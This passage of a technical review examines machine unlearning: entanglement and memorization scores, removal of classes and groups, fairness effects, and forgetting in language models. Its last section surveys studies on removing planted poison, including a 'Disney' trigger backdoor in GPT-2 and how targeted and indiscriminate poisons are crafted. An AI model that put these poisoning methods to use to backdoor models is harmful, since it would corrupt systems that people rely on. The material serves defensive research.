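The other property that Zhao and colleagues tested is entanglement, meaning how far the forget set and the retain set overlap inside the model. They represent each picture by the numbers in the network's last layer before the one that chooses a label. Let φᵢ be those numbers for picture *i*, μ_S and μ_R the averages for the forget and retain sets, and μ the average for all the training data. The entanglement score is

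ES = [ mean over *R* of (φᵢ − μ_R)² + mean over *S* of (φᵢ − μ_S)² ] / [ ½ ((μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²) ].

The top of the fraction measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart their centers are. Two tight clusters far from each other get a low score. Zhao and colleagues expected a high score to make removal harder, because changes aimed at one set would also affect the other.

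The formula gives random subsets very high scores. Let *V* be the average squared distance of the training pictures from their center. A random forget set and its retain set are each about as spread out as the whole dataset, so the numerator is about 2*V*. The center of a forget set of *n* random pictures should lie at a squared distance of about *V*/*n* from the overall center, and the retain set's center should lie even closer. The denominator is then about *V*/(2*n*), so the score is about 4*n*, or 12,000 for 3,000 pictures.

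Removing a random subset should change the model very little, so a high score can mean that the subset had little effect to remove. The score also depends on the size of the set. For example, 100 random pictures would score only about 400.

Published entanglement scores can also be misleading about which examples are hardest to remove. Zhao and colleagues' low-memorization set scored 21,134 and their high-memorization set 14,737, which makes the low-memorization set more entangled by this measure. Yet leaving the model unchanged works almost perfectly for that set and fails for the high-memorization set. The score compares the center of the forget set with the center of the retained data, and a model can learn very different things from sets with the same center.

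To test entanglement itself, the researchers sorted pictures by distance from the overall center and formed three more sets of 3,000, with entanglement scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least. Fine-tuning's ToW score fell from 0.952 to 0.908 and SalUn's from 0.783 to 0.618. But the average memorization score also rose across the three sets, from 0.08 to 0.39, and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 95.1% to 77.3%. Even the original model, with no unlearning applied, had its ToW score fall from 0.944 to 0.759. At least part of the effect attributed to entanglement therefore comes from memorization.

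Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling suffers most because a wrong label on one picture spreads to its neighbors in the retain set. The accuracies for SalUn don't fit this explanation well. Its retain-set accuracy rose from 91.4% on the least entangled set to almost 100% on the most entangled one. Its forget-set accuracy fell to 40.7%, far below the retrained model's 77.3%, so its main problem on these pictures was removing too much.

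### Splitting the forget set first

If different methods suit different examples, a developer could divide the forget set and treat each part separately. Zhao and colleagues call this approach RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm) and tested it on a CIFAR-10 forget set with 1,000 pictures each of low, medium and high memorization. RUM made no change to the model for the low group, fine-tuned it to remove the medium group, and then used SalUn on the high group. Its ToW was 0.965, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning and 0.731 for SalUn when each treated the whole set.

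Most of that improvement came from the split. Fine-tuning alone reached 0.937 when applied to the three groups in turn, and the remaining difference from RUM is within the experiment's uncertainty. Dividing the set into three random parts did not help, as fine-tuning then scored only 0.712. The order of treatment also seems to repair some damage. SalUn, applied to all three groups, first lowered accuracy on the least memorized pictures too far, but training in the later steps restored it.

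These results probably overstate how well RUM would work in practice. The forget set contained equal numbers of examples from three extremes, but Zhao and colleagues note that the vast majority of training examples have low memorization scores. They also tuned each step to match a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have.

*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) points out another obstacle, the amount of computation required. Calculating memorization scores means training many models with and without each example. Judging from Zhao and colleagues' timings, doing this for CIFAR-10 took more than 900 times as much computation as retraining once. They offer a substitute that averages the model's confidence in the correct label over training, which takes about 17% of the computation of one retraining. It ranked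 CIFAR-10 pictures in roughly the reverse order of their memorization scores, with a correlation of −0.80. RUM still improved on the ordinary methods when it used this substitute.

### Difficulty in language models

Most work on language models has found the opposite ordering from Zhao and colleagues, seemingly because it tests success differently. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) added small random disturbances to a model's weights and measured the relative change in the log-probability the model gave to a text. They expected texts whose probability barely changed to be harder to remove, by analogy with human memories that survive a mild head injury. Common and highly probable text was the most stable, while complex text and text with rare words were less stable.

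To check this measure, they unlearned ten randomly chosen samples from each of two benchmarks and counted the updates needed to bring the model's accuracy on each sample below a threshold. The more stable samples took more updates. This test measures whether the model can still produce the text, not whether a model retrained without it could. Common sentences, like ordinary photographs, are hard to remove in the second sense because much of the remaining data supports them.

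Feng and colleagues also showed that the choice of samples to forget can change which method looks better. Negative preference optimization, which trains a model to avoid the text it should forget as it would a bad answer, usually preserved more of the model's other abilities than gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, but on some samples the order reversed. Researchers often compare methods on one small forget set, so the ranking could depend on which samples were drawn.

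Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict difficulty from the model's internal workings before anyone unlearns anything. They used Fan and colleagues' objective to pick reference groups of easy and hard examples, then found the circuit for each group, meaning the internal connections that matter most to the model's answers. If *s_E* and *s_H* are the similarities of a new example's circuit to the easy and hard circuits, its difficulty score is

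(1 − *s_E*) / [(1 − *s_E*) + (1 − *s_H*)].

A score near 1 predicts that the example will be hard to remove. Examples that were easy to remove relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while hard ones relied more on connections near the output.

They tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, by measuring how far the model's answers departed from the text it should have forgotten. Across four unlearning methods, this measure averaged 57.8 on the benchmark's usual forget set, 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard to forget, and 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy. Unlearning the hard set also reduced accuracy on retained questions slightly more.

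Difficulty is partly predictable, but the existing predictors don't agree. Across TOFU, the circuit score had a correlation of −0.27 with the score based on random disturbances, although both should rise with difficulty. Cheng and colleagues also describe examples with low loss after unlearning as highly memorized, but low loss could instead mean that the model can infer the answer from other data, which Zhao and colleagues would count as low memorization. Memorization is more plausible for TOFU's invented facts than for ordinary text, but retraining without the examples would distinguish the two explanations directly.

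### What "worst case" has to specify

Evaluators who claim to use the worst-case forget set should say which goal it is worst for. If the goal is to erase information, the worst examples are those whose information the model can also learn from the retained data, and the evaluator needs to measure what the model can still do. Checking that it matches a model retrained without those examples would be too weak a test, since the retrained model may have the same information.

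If the goal is to match retraining, highly memorized examples are the natural choice because an unchanged model behaves differently from a retrained one on them. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses memorization scores to build forget sets of graded difficulty, but the hardest set can differ by method. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling did worst on the medium-memorization set, and SalUn did about equally badly on the low and medium sets. A fair comparison would therefore include low, medium and high memorization sets.

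Testing whether removal keeps the model useful may require yet another set of examples. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies coherence, a measure of how training on the forget set interacts with training on the retain set. Its theory predicts that when coherence is high, removal damages what the model should keep. The paper also proves that, in a simple two-layer network, more memorization keeps unlearning stable under a wider range of conditions, which it describes as making forgetting easier.

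That result concerns the stability of the process rather than the distance from a retrained model, so its conflict with Zhao and colleagues' findings may be only apparent. The result also may not carry over to larger networks. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, retain-set accuracy was 99.2% after plain gradient ascent was used to remove the least memorized pictures and 93.3% after it was used to remove the most memorized. The researchers had tuned the method for its overall score on each set, so it may have made larger changes where there was more to remove.

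The worst case also depends on what information the method receives. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Any guarantee that covers every possible request is then limited by the hardest one, in which two different datasets gave the same model only because both included the deleted examples. Suppose a model records only the largest number in its training data. Training on 3 and 10 gives the same model as training on 7 and 10. If someone asks to delete the 10, the correct new model is 3 in one case and 7 in the other, but the old model and the request are identical in both cases, so the method can't determine which is correct. A developer who still had the retain set could look up the remaining number.

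## What changes when the target is a coherent group?

Removing a coherent group should usually change a model noticeably, so a method that does nothing can't get a respectable score the way it often can with a random subset. But a method may pass the test by blocking a single label. Removal can also harm the people or facts most similar to the group, even when the model exactly matches one retrained without the group.

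### Removing a whole class

A retrained model never learned the removed label, so zero accuracy on that class is the correct result, and a developer can aim for it without a retrained model to compare against. But there are many ways to reach zero, and the easiest is to delete the label from the model's list of possible answers, which leaves everything it learned from the pictures in place.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) tested the removal of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen at random, from a 50-layer network. Its output score is Zhao and colleagues' tug-of-war score, multiplied over four sets of pictures instead of three. The four sets are the training and test pictures of the removed classes and those of the retained classes.

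None of the nine methods tested just deletes the 100 labels, but the reported figures allow an estimate of how that would score. Accuracy on the removed classes would be zero, as it should be. Accuracy on the retained classes would stay close to the original model's, which was 4.1 points above the retrained model's on training pictures and 0.9 points on test pictures. The score would be about 0.959 × 0.991, or 0.95. The best of the nine methods scored 0.96, and the second best scored 0.94. A developer who saw only these scores couldn't distinguish the best methods from deleting the labels.

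Adding a membership attack doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent came within two points of the retrained model on the membership measure, but it ruined the model, cutting its accuracy on training pictures from the retained classes to 11.4%. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on a smaller dataset. There, gradient ascent matched the retrained model's 0% accuracy on the removed classes and kept 99% accuracy on the rest, but its membership score was 92%, compared with under 2% for the retrained model.

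The choice of classes matters too. Kim and colleagues compared the models' internal representations using a similarity score that is 100% for identical representations. The model retrained without 100 random classes was still 88% similar to the original. They suggest that the remaining ImageNet classes include enough related ones for a model to learn much the same features.

They therefore also removed the 100 classes most similar to a second dataset, such as one of bird species, and tested the models' representations on that dataset. The task proved harder than it had looked with random classes. The retrained model resembled the original less, and less still when they removed 200 or 300 classes. The two methods with the best output scores kept those scores high, but their representation scores fell as the number of classes grew, because their models stayed similar to the original while the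 retrained model became less similar to it.

A class is an extreme kind of group because removing it also removes its label. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) treats the removal of a subclass, whose broader label remains, as a special case of random forgetting. This is misleading for a group like the rockets in Foster and colleagues' experiment. The retrained model misclassified most of them, even though the label "vehicles" was still available.

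### Why a group moves the model more than random examples do

Each training example pulls the model's weights in some direction. When training ends, these pulls roughly balance. Removing a group of examples upsets the balance by the sum of their pulls, which is larger when the pulls point the same way.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied a standard formula for this effect. Let θ be the trained weights, ℓᵢ the loss on example *i*, and *f* some quantity of interest, such as the model's prediction for one test example. The predicted change in *f* from removing a group *W* is

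∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples *i* in *W*,

where *H* is the curvature of the training loss, which measures how firmly the data hold the weights in place. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from privacy theory: the guarantee for a group depends on the size of its members' summed contributions.

Suppose 500 examples each pull on the weights with a strength of 1. Their combined pull is 500 if they all pull in the same direction, but only about √500, or 22, if their directions are unrelated. Real groups fall between these extremes, but the example explains why a large random subset can leave the weights nearly unchanged while a coherent group of the same size moves them a long way.

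Koh and colleagues tested the formula by retraining simple classifiers without various groups of training examples. For each of five datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. Most groups were coherent, for example because their members shared a feature or clustered together. The formula ranked the groups' effects well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but it usually underestimated how large the effects were.

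The prediction is too low because *H* still includes the group's curvature, which limits how far the weights move. Removing the group also removes that curvature, so the weights move further than predicted. In the simplest case, with a quadratic loss and a single weight, a group that supplies a share *p* of the curvature has a true effect 1/(1 − *p*) times the predicted one. A random tenth of the data supplies about a tenth of the curvature, so the prediction is only about 10% too low. If a group supplies nine-tenths of the curvature, the true effect is ten times the prediction.

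A group's size can be a poor guide to its effect. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, Koh and colleagues found no correlation between how many examples a worker wrote and their influence on the model. These experiments used only simple models. For neural networks, *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested an existing method of bounding a group's effect and found the bounds too loose to distinguish forget sets that needed different amounts of unlearning.

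### When half of a small group leaves

Most deletion requests would remove only some members of a group. The remaining members still use the model, which now has less data about people like them. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by removing half of one group from each of three image datasets and retraining.

| Group that lost half its pictures | Accuracy on new pictures of the group: original model | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting | Overall test accuracy: original, then retrained |
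|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (celebrity photographs) | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 95.9%, 95.9% |
| Water birds shown on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 87.7%, 86.5% |
| African Americans aged 20–29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 57.2%, 56.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, so it does not show the harm to the group. Comparison with a retrained model does not show it either, because retraining causes the harm. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would have the same 12.5-point loss in the last row.

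Small groups lose the most accuracy when their examples are removed. Blond men made up 0.8% of the celebrity photographs, and when De Min and colleagues removed 90% of those examples, accuracy on the group fell by about 20 points. Non-blond women made up 44% of the photographs, and removing the same share of their examples had little effect on accuracy for them.

Their remedy is to show the model the remaining members more often during retraining, so that the group keeps its original share of the examples. If half the members are deleted, the others appear about twice as often. This requires only the group's original size, not the deleted pictures. It works less well for the water birds, probably because the dataset has so few pictures of them on land that the model overfits to those that remain.

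De Min and colleagues then used the reweighted model as the reference for approximate methods, scoring each by its average distance from the reference over six measures. Here again, an untouched model can score as well as an unlearning method. For the celebrity photographs, the published averages were about 0.8 points for both the untouched model and their own method, which was the best in the comparison. The untouched model was about as accurate on the pictures to be forgotten as on new pictures of blond men, so there was little to remove. The water birds made a better test, with distances of about 8.8 points for the untouched model and 2.5 for their method.

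Removing a group can also affect other groups. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies how a model that has forgotten one demographic group may assign that group's members to a related group. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that handle images and text. One group partly or completely dominates the benchmark's forget set, and models are scored on both the removal and the fairness of their later predictions.

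### The same emails with a rare area code

The closest direct comparison of random, planted and naturally grouped targets is *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025). They used about 536,000 emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, but 484, from Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears only once, so a random forget set would almost never include it.

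They fine-tuned language models on samples of these emails and built three forget sets, each about 1% of the training data. The first was a random set of emails containing phone numbers. The second, the canary set, contained the same emails with each area code changed to 484. The third, the minority set, contained real emails with the rarest area codes. "Minority" here means any under-represented value in the data, demographic or not.

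Emails with rare area codes might also be unusual in length, subject or style, any of which could make them easier to memorize. Changing only the area code rules out these explanations. The random and canary cases have the same retained emails and the same retrained model, so any difference in leakage must come from the area code.

To measure leakage, they compared how well a membership attack works on the unlearned and retrained models:

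PrivLeak = [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained).

The attack ranks emails by how likely they are to have been in the training data. AUC is the probability that it ranks a forgotten email above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. If the AUC is 0.50 on the retrained model and 0.65 on the unlearned one, PrivLeak is 0.30. Perfect unlearning gives zero. A negative value means that the attack ranks the forgotten emails lower on the unlearned model than on a model that never trained on them, which can also reveal the removal.

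The table shows PrivLeak for GPT-2 on the phone-number data, using an attack based on the least likely fifth of the tokens. The full experiment also covered the much larger Llama-2 7B and two other datasets, which defined rarity by email domain and by the year of a European Court of Human Rights judgment. It included two more attacks, one based on the model's loss on the text and the other on that loss adjusted for how far the text can be compressed. The researchers count six unlearning methods, treating CF-k and EUk as one. EUk retrains the last few layers from scratch instead of fine-tuning them.

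| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Random labels | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| EUk | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |
| CF-k | 0.298 | 0.435 | 0.514 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with ordinary training) | 0.293 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning (adds noise to training and unlearning) | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

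In most cases, leakage was at least 20% higher for the canary and minority sets than for the random set. A company that tested only random deletions would therefore underestimate the risk to people with unusual data.

The first row suggests that the extra leakage was there before unlearning, when leakage was already 49% higher for the canaries and 75% higher for the minority emails than for the random set. CF-k, NegGrad+ and SCRUB barely changed any of the three figures. Gradient ascent removed about half of the leakage for the random set and two-thirds for the minority set, while EUk removed a larger share for the random set. The model had memorized more of the rare data to begin with, and most of the methods left that memorization in place, so the results don't show that unlearning methods generally work worse on rare data.

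Giving every canary the code 484 also changes more than rarity. The code is no longer rare in the training data, and the canaries become a small coherent group that shares it. Removing them removes nearly every use of the code, somewhat as removing a class removes its label. Giving each email a different rare code would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of sharing a feature.

Some of the largest differences should be interpreted with more caution. For rare email domains in GPT-2, PrivLeak was 1.468 before unlearning, compared with 0.529 for random emails. Because AUC can't exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC on the rare emails must have been 0.41 or less. By this measure, the rare emails looked less like training data than the test emails did, although the retrained model had trained on neither. PrivLeak divides by the retrained model's AUC, so such a low value inflates the score.

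On Llama-2, the order sometimes reversed. Gradient ascent on the phone-number data scored −0.625 for the random set, −0.459 for the canaries and −0.517 for the minority emails, so it overshot most on the random set. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting whichever of the three scores is furthest from zero, which captures the worst result even when it comes from the random set.

### Removing a topic from a language model

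Unlike a class, a topic usually doesn't come with a list of its members. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance authors that votes to have all its members' novels deleted from a model's training data. The guild could list the novels, but not every review, quotation and fan page that repeats passages from them. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, treat finding the forget set as a problem in its own right.

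*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of what to forget matters. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. In a typical request, a model must stop reproducing 50 of these works word for word but still be able to answer questions about them. At least 147 documents in one training collection contain some or all of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The song's text also appears in a Python file and a restaurant review. A newer song overlaps with training data collected before the song's release because it quotes a poem from 1910.

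The researchers built forget sets in two main ways. They either searched the training data for text resembling the requested works or used the passages on which they would later test the model. No real developer could use the test passages, but doing so removes the problem of finding the right text. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to the same forget sets. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimization, UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own outputs, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the target text. "Suppressed" below refers to the reduction in the number of passages the model could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%, averaged over three models.

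| Forget set | Method | Requested works suppressed | Other works suppressed | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Found by search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Found by search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

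UNDIAL suppressed nearly all of the requested passages with the same forget sets as SimNPO, so SimNPO's results alone don't show that search finds the wrong text. Every combination that strongly suppressed the requested works also suppressed most of the others, so none was selective. Jha and colleagues suspect that different works share supporting text. UNDIAL's results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model became less likely to recite any text but kept its other abilities. The forget sets also differed in size, so some of the difference between search and test passages may come from the amount of training.

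Collateral damage can occur even when the target is a single fact. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on unlearning experiments, describes training a model not to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model also unlearned "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect barely carried over to languages with other alphabets, and it did not lower the probability of wrong answers such as "Paris" for Italy. The researchers think the model was mostly losing its understanding of the English word "capital". In an explainer on unlearning, Georgiev, Park and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained to do badly on the Harry Potter books will probably lose a lot of ordinary English too.

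The progress report's remedy is to change a weight only if the forget set and the retain set push it in the same direction. This avoids some of the damage instead of trying to repair it afterward.

Protecting related knowledge during unlearning may let the model infer the fact it was supposed to forget. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to remove 200 facts from each of two language models. One fact was that the architecture firm B+H created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned this fact high confidence, but it still linked B+H with the company Brookfield Office Properties, and that company with Brookfield Place.

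Another language model judged how easily someone could infer each fact, first from the unlearned model's confidence in the fact itself and then from its related knowledge as well. In most cases, counting the related knowledge lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. Some methods did well on both tests by destroying the surrounding knowledge. One version of NegGrad+ scored 0.956 out of 1 on the direct test and 0.904 on the broader one, but left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighboring facts unchanged. Negative preference optimization did better in one setting, leaving 93.6% of those answers unchanged while scoring 0.690 and 0.585.

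A model retrained without the statement about Brookfield Place might make the same inference, which would matter only if the purpose were to keep the fact secret.

### When is a group easier to remove than a random subset?

A group is easier to remove when it has its own label and the only goal is for the model to stop using that label. The developer knows the correct result in advance, and the change is large enough to measure. In *MUBox*, for example, Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better on a whole class than on randomly chosen pictures.

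A group is harder to remove when it shares most of its features with data that should stay, as one capital city does with the others. It is also harder to remove when its members are rare enough that the model has memorized them individually, or when the model must lose an ability it can learn from related examples in the retain set.

The ranking of unlearning methods can also change with the number of groups targeted. De Min and colleagues removed half the members of one, nine or 25 groups of faces and scored four methods out of 100 on their average closeness to the reweighted retrained model. With one group, SCRUB tied for first with 98.7 and SalUn came last with 97.2. With 25 groups, SCRUB came last with 97.1 and SalUn scored 98.0. The forget set also grows with the number of groups, which may explain part of the reversal.

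## Does unlearning remove planted poison when all of it has been found?

Unlearning removes only some kinds of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. Most methods can disable a simple patch backdoor in an image classifier, but none of the eight methods in the broadest study removed every subtler kind of poison.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and describes poison as an especially informative test of unlearning methods. Attackers design poison to change what a model does on other inputs, so a method can't pass just by stopping the model from repeating the poisoned examples.

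### Four kinds of poison

The broadest study is *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* by Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026). They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In most experiments they poisoned about 1.5% of the training data, or 750 pictures for CIFAR-10.

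The researchers tested fine-tuning on the retain set, the same fine-tuning with random noise added to each update, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, CF-k, EUk, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening. Each method got the full list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training, which meant ten passes through the data for the image classifier and one for GPT-2. The researchers consider this limit generous, because a tenth of the computation used to train a large model is still a lot.

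Targeted poison makes a model misclassify one specific test picture. The attacker slightly alters training pictures, but keeps their correct labels, so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. Removal succeeds if the model misclassifies the targets no more often than a retrained model does. The attack failed on 71.2% of 100 targets before any unlearning, so only about 29 could be used to test removal.

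The tests on GPT-2 used backdoor poison, which links a trigger to a wrong answer. The trigger was the word "Disney", and the attacker gave false labels to the 355 training reviews that contained it. Among test reviews containing "Disney", the score is the share that still get the attacker's answer.

Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on everything. The attacker picks a set of weights that performs badly, then alters training pictures until training no longer pushes the model away from those weights. Test accuracy measures both the damage from the poison and the recovery after unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the pictures could change, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

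Gaussian poison is random noise added to correctly labelled examples. It does no noticeable harm to the model. An evaluator adds it only to check later whether the model still carries a trace of it, so it is a kind of canary.

### How the Gaussian test works

For each selected picture *x*, the evaluator draws random noise ξ, with variance ε² for every pixel value, and saves a copy. The model trains on *x* + ξ. After unlearning, the evaluator returns to the clean picture *x* and calculates *g*, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient describes how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The picture's score is

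*I* = ⟨*g*, ξ⟩ / (ε‖*g*‖),

where ⟨*g*, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*.

If the model never trained on the noise, *g* does not depend on ξ. The numerator is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, with variance ε²‖*g*‖². Dividing by ε‖*g*‖ gives a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. After perfect unlearning, the saved noise should therefore score no differently from freshly drawn noise.

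If a trace remains, the average score moves away from zero. Training lowered the loss at *x* + ξ, so a small step from the clean picture toward the noisy one should tend to lower the loss, which makes the score negative. In one example from Pawelczyk and colleagues, the average was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after fine-tuning with added noise, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise. They describe the shift as positive, but only its size matters for the test.

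A single picture provides very little evidence. With a shift of 0.346, a test that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise should correctly flag about 2.4% of the noise that the model trained on (1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.346), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal). But if the scores are roughly independent, the average over 750 pictures has a standard error of about 1/√750, or 0.037, so the original shift is more than nine standard errors from zero and the shift after unlearning is more than six.

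The Gaussian test therefore needs only one training run. Strong membership attacks such as LiRA may need hundreds of stand-in models to estimate how a model would behave on an ordinary example it wasn't trained on. In the Gaussian test, the standard normal distribution already provides that comparison. Preparing and checking the noise takes about half a minute for the image classifier, while creating the indiscriminate poison takes about a week.

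The study also used a standard membership attack based on the model's loss. At a 1% false positive rate, this attack could hardly identify the forget set even before unlearning, so most unlearning methods appeared to succeed.

### What the eight methods left behind

The table shows results for the image classifier with 750 poisoned pictures. "Flagged" is the share of noised pictures that the Gaussian test identifies at a 1% false positive rate, so 1% is ideal. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

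| Method | Gaussian: flagged | Gaussian: test accuracy | Indiscriminate: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1% (in theory) | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.8% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuning with added noise | 1.5% | 87.3% | 10.0% |
| CF-k | 2.7% | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% | 49.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
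| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10.0% |
| SCRUB | – | – | 85.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, and 87% when there were 1,250 poisoned pictures, but it did not reduce the trace left by the Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning with noise added to the updates removed much of that trace, but it left the indiscriminately poisoned classifier no more accurate than guessing. The two methods differ only in the added noise, so better settings might have prevented this loss of accuracy.

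CF-k and EUk, which change only the last few layers, left the classifier less accurate than the poison had. EUk's accuracy rose from 29.3% after two passes to 49.9% after ten and was still rising when the computation budget ran out, so the limit explains some of its failure. SCRUB recovered half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned pictures and about three-quarters with 1,250, so it seems too harsh to say, as Pawelczyk and colleagues do, that it fails completely on indiscriminate poison.

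No method removed the targeted or backdoor poison as well as retraining did. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier, but it also lowered test accuracy by well over ten points. Selective Synaptic Dampening didn't remove the Gaussian noise at any setting the researchers tried, even when they dampened enough weights to damage the classifier.

The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. After EUk, the backdoored model had 0% accuracy and a 100% poison success rate. The researchers suspect that resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to produce text. If so, the 100% success rate reflects a broken model rather than a successful attack.

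The Gaussian signal in GPT-2 was also weak. Text has no pixels, so the researchers added the noise to the numbers that represent each token. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned and a false positive rate of 10%, the test flagged only 11.9% of the poisoned reviews before unlearning, which made it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. With 2.5% poisoned, it flagged 14.3%. Fine-tuning with added noise cut this to 11.0%, but its test accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

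### Why poison might be harder to remove than ordinary data

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's weights further than ordinary data does, so undoing the change takes more updates than the budget allows. They tested this by training logistic regression, a simple classifier, on features that a neural network had extracted from CIFAR-10. Such a classifier has a single best set of weights for each dataset, so differences between models come from the data, not chance. Removing 384 poisoned pictures moved the weights further than removing 384 random clean ones, whether the poison was targeted or indiscriminate.

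They also suggest that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data cannot correct. To test this, they generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 features each. The first 50 features had a variance of 1, and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. They then added 1,000 examples of indiscriminate poison. The clean examples pushed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one needed to undo the poison.

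Fine-tuning on clean data corrects the weights of high-variance features much faster than those of low-variance features. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error and the features are uncorrelated. Each step then shrinks the error in a feature's weight by a fraction equal to the step size times the feature's variance. With a step size of 0.1, an error in one of the first 50 weights shrinks by a tenth per step and is almost gone after 100 steps. An error in one of the other 950 shrinks by only a hundred-thousandth per step, so 99.9% of it remains after 100 steps.

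These experiments don't fully explain what happened in the neural networks. The perpendicular direction appeared with indiscriminate poison, the kind that fine-tuning handled best in the image classifier. Neither experiment included Gaussian noise, which fine-tuning didn't reduce at all.

The second experiment also compared the poison with a coherent group of clean examples rather than a random subset. Half of the data followed one labelling rule and half followed another, and all 3,200 of the removed clean examples came from the same half.

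The researchers conclude that a method has to train on the poisoned examples to undo their effect. But gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all do this, and none worked consistently.

### When the model already fits everything

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, explain why training on the poisoned examples may not be enough to remove their effect. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. A clean example has features (1, 0) and target 2, and a poisoned example has features (1, 1) and target 5. Training on both gives the weights (2, 3), which fit both examples exactly.

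The model now has no error on either example, so the gradient of the loss is zero on both. Neither fine-tuning on the clean example nor gradient ascent on the poisoned one changes the weights. Retraining on the clean example alone would give weights of (2, 0).

Block and colleagues prove more generally that if a model fits every training example exactly, an update built from the loss gradients does not change the weights, apart from any noise the method adds. Real classifiers rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so their gradients are small but not zero. Gradient ascent can clearly still change their weights, given how much damage it does.

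To fix this, they look for the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the linear case, this means deleting the part of the weights that lies outside the directions used by the retained examples, which turns (2, 3) into (2, 0). Fine-tuning can't reach that part if poison does move a model in directions that clean data don't cover. For neural networks, their method MinNorm-OG approximates this by alternating between ordinary training on the retained data and shrinking the weights in ways that should barely affect predictions on those data.

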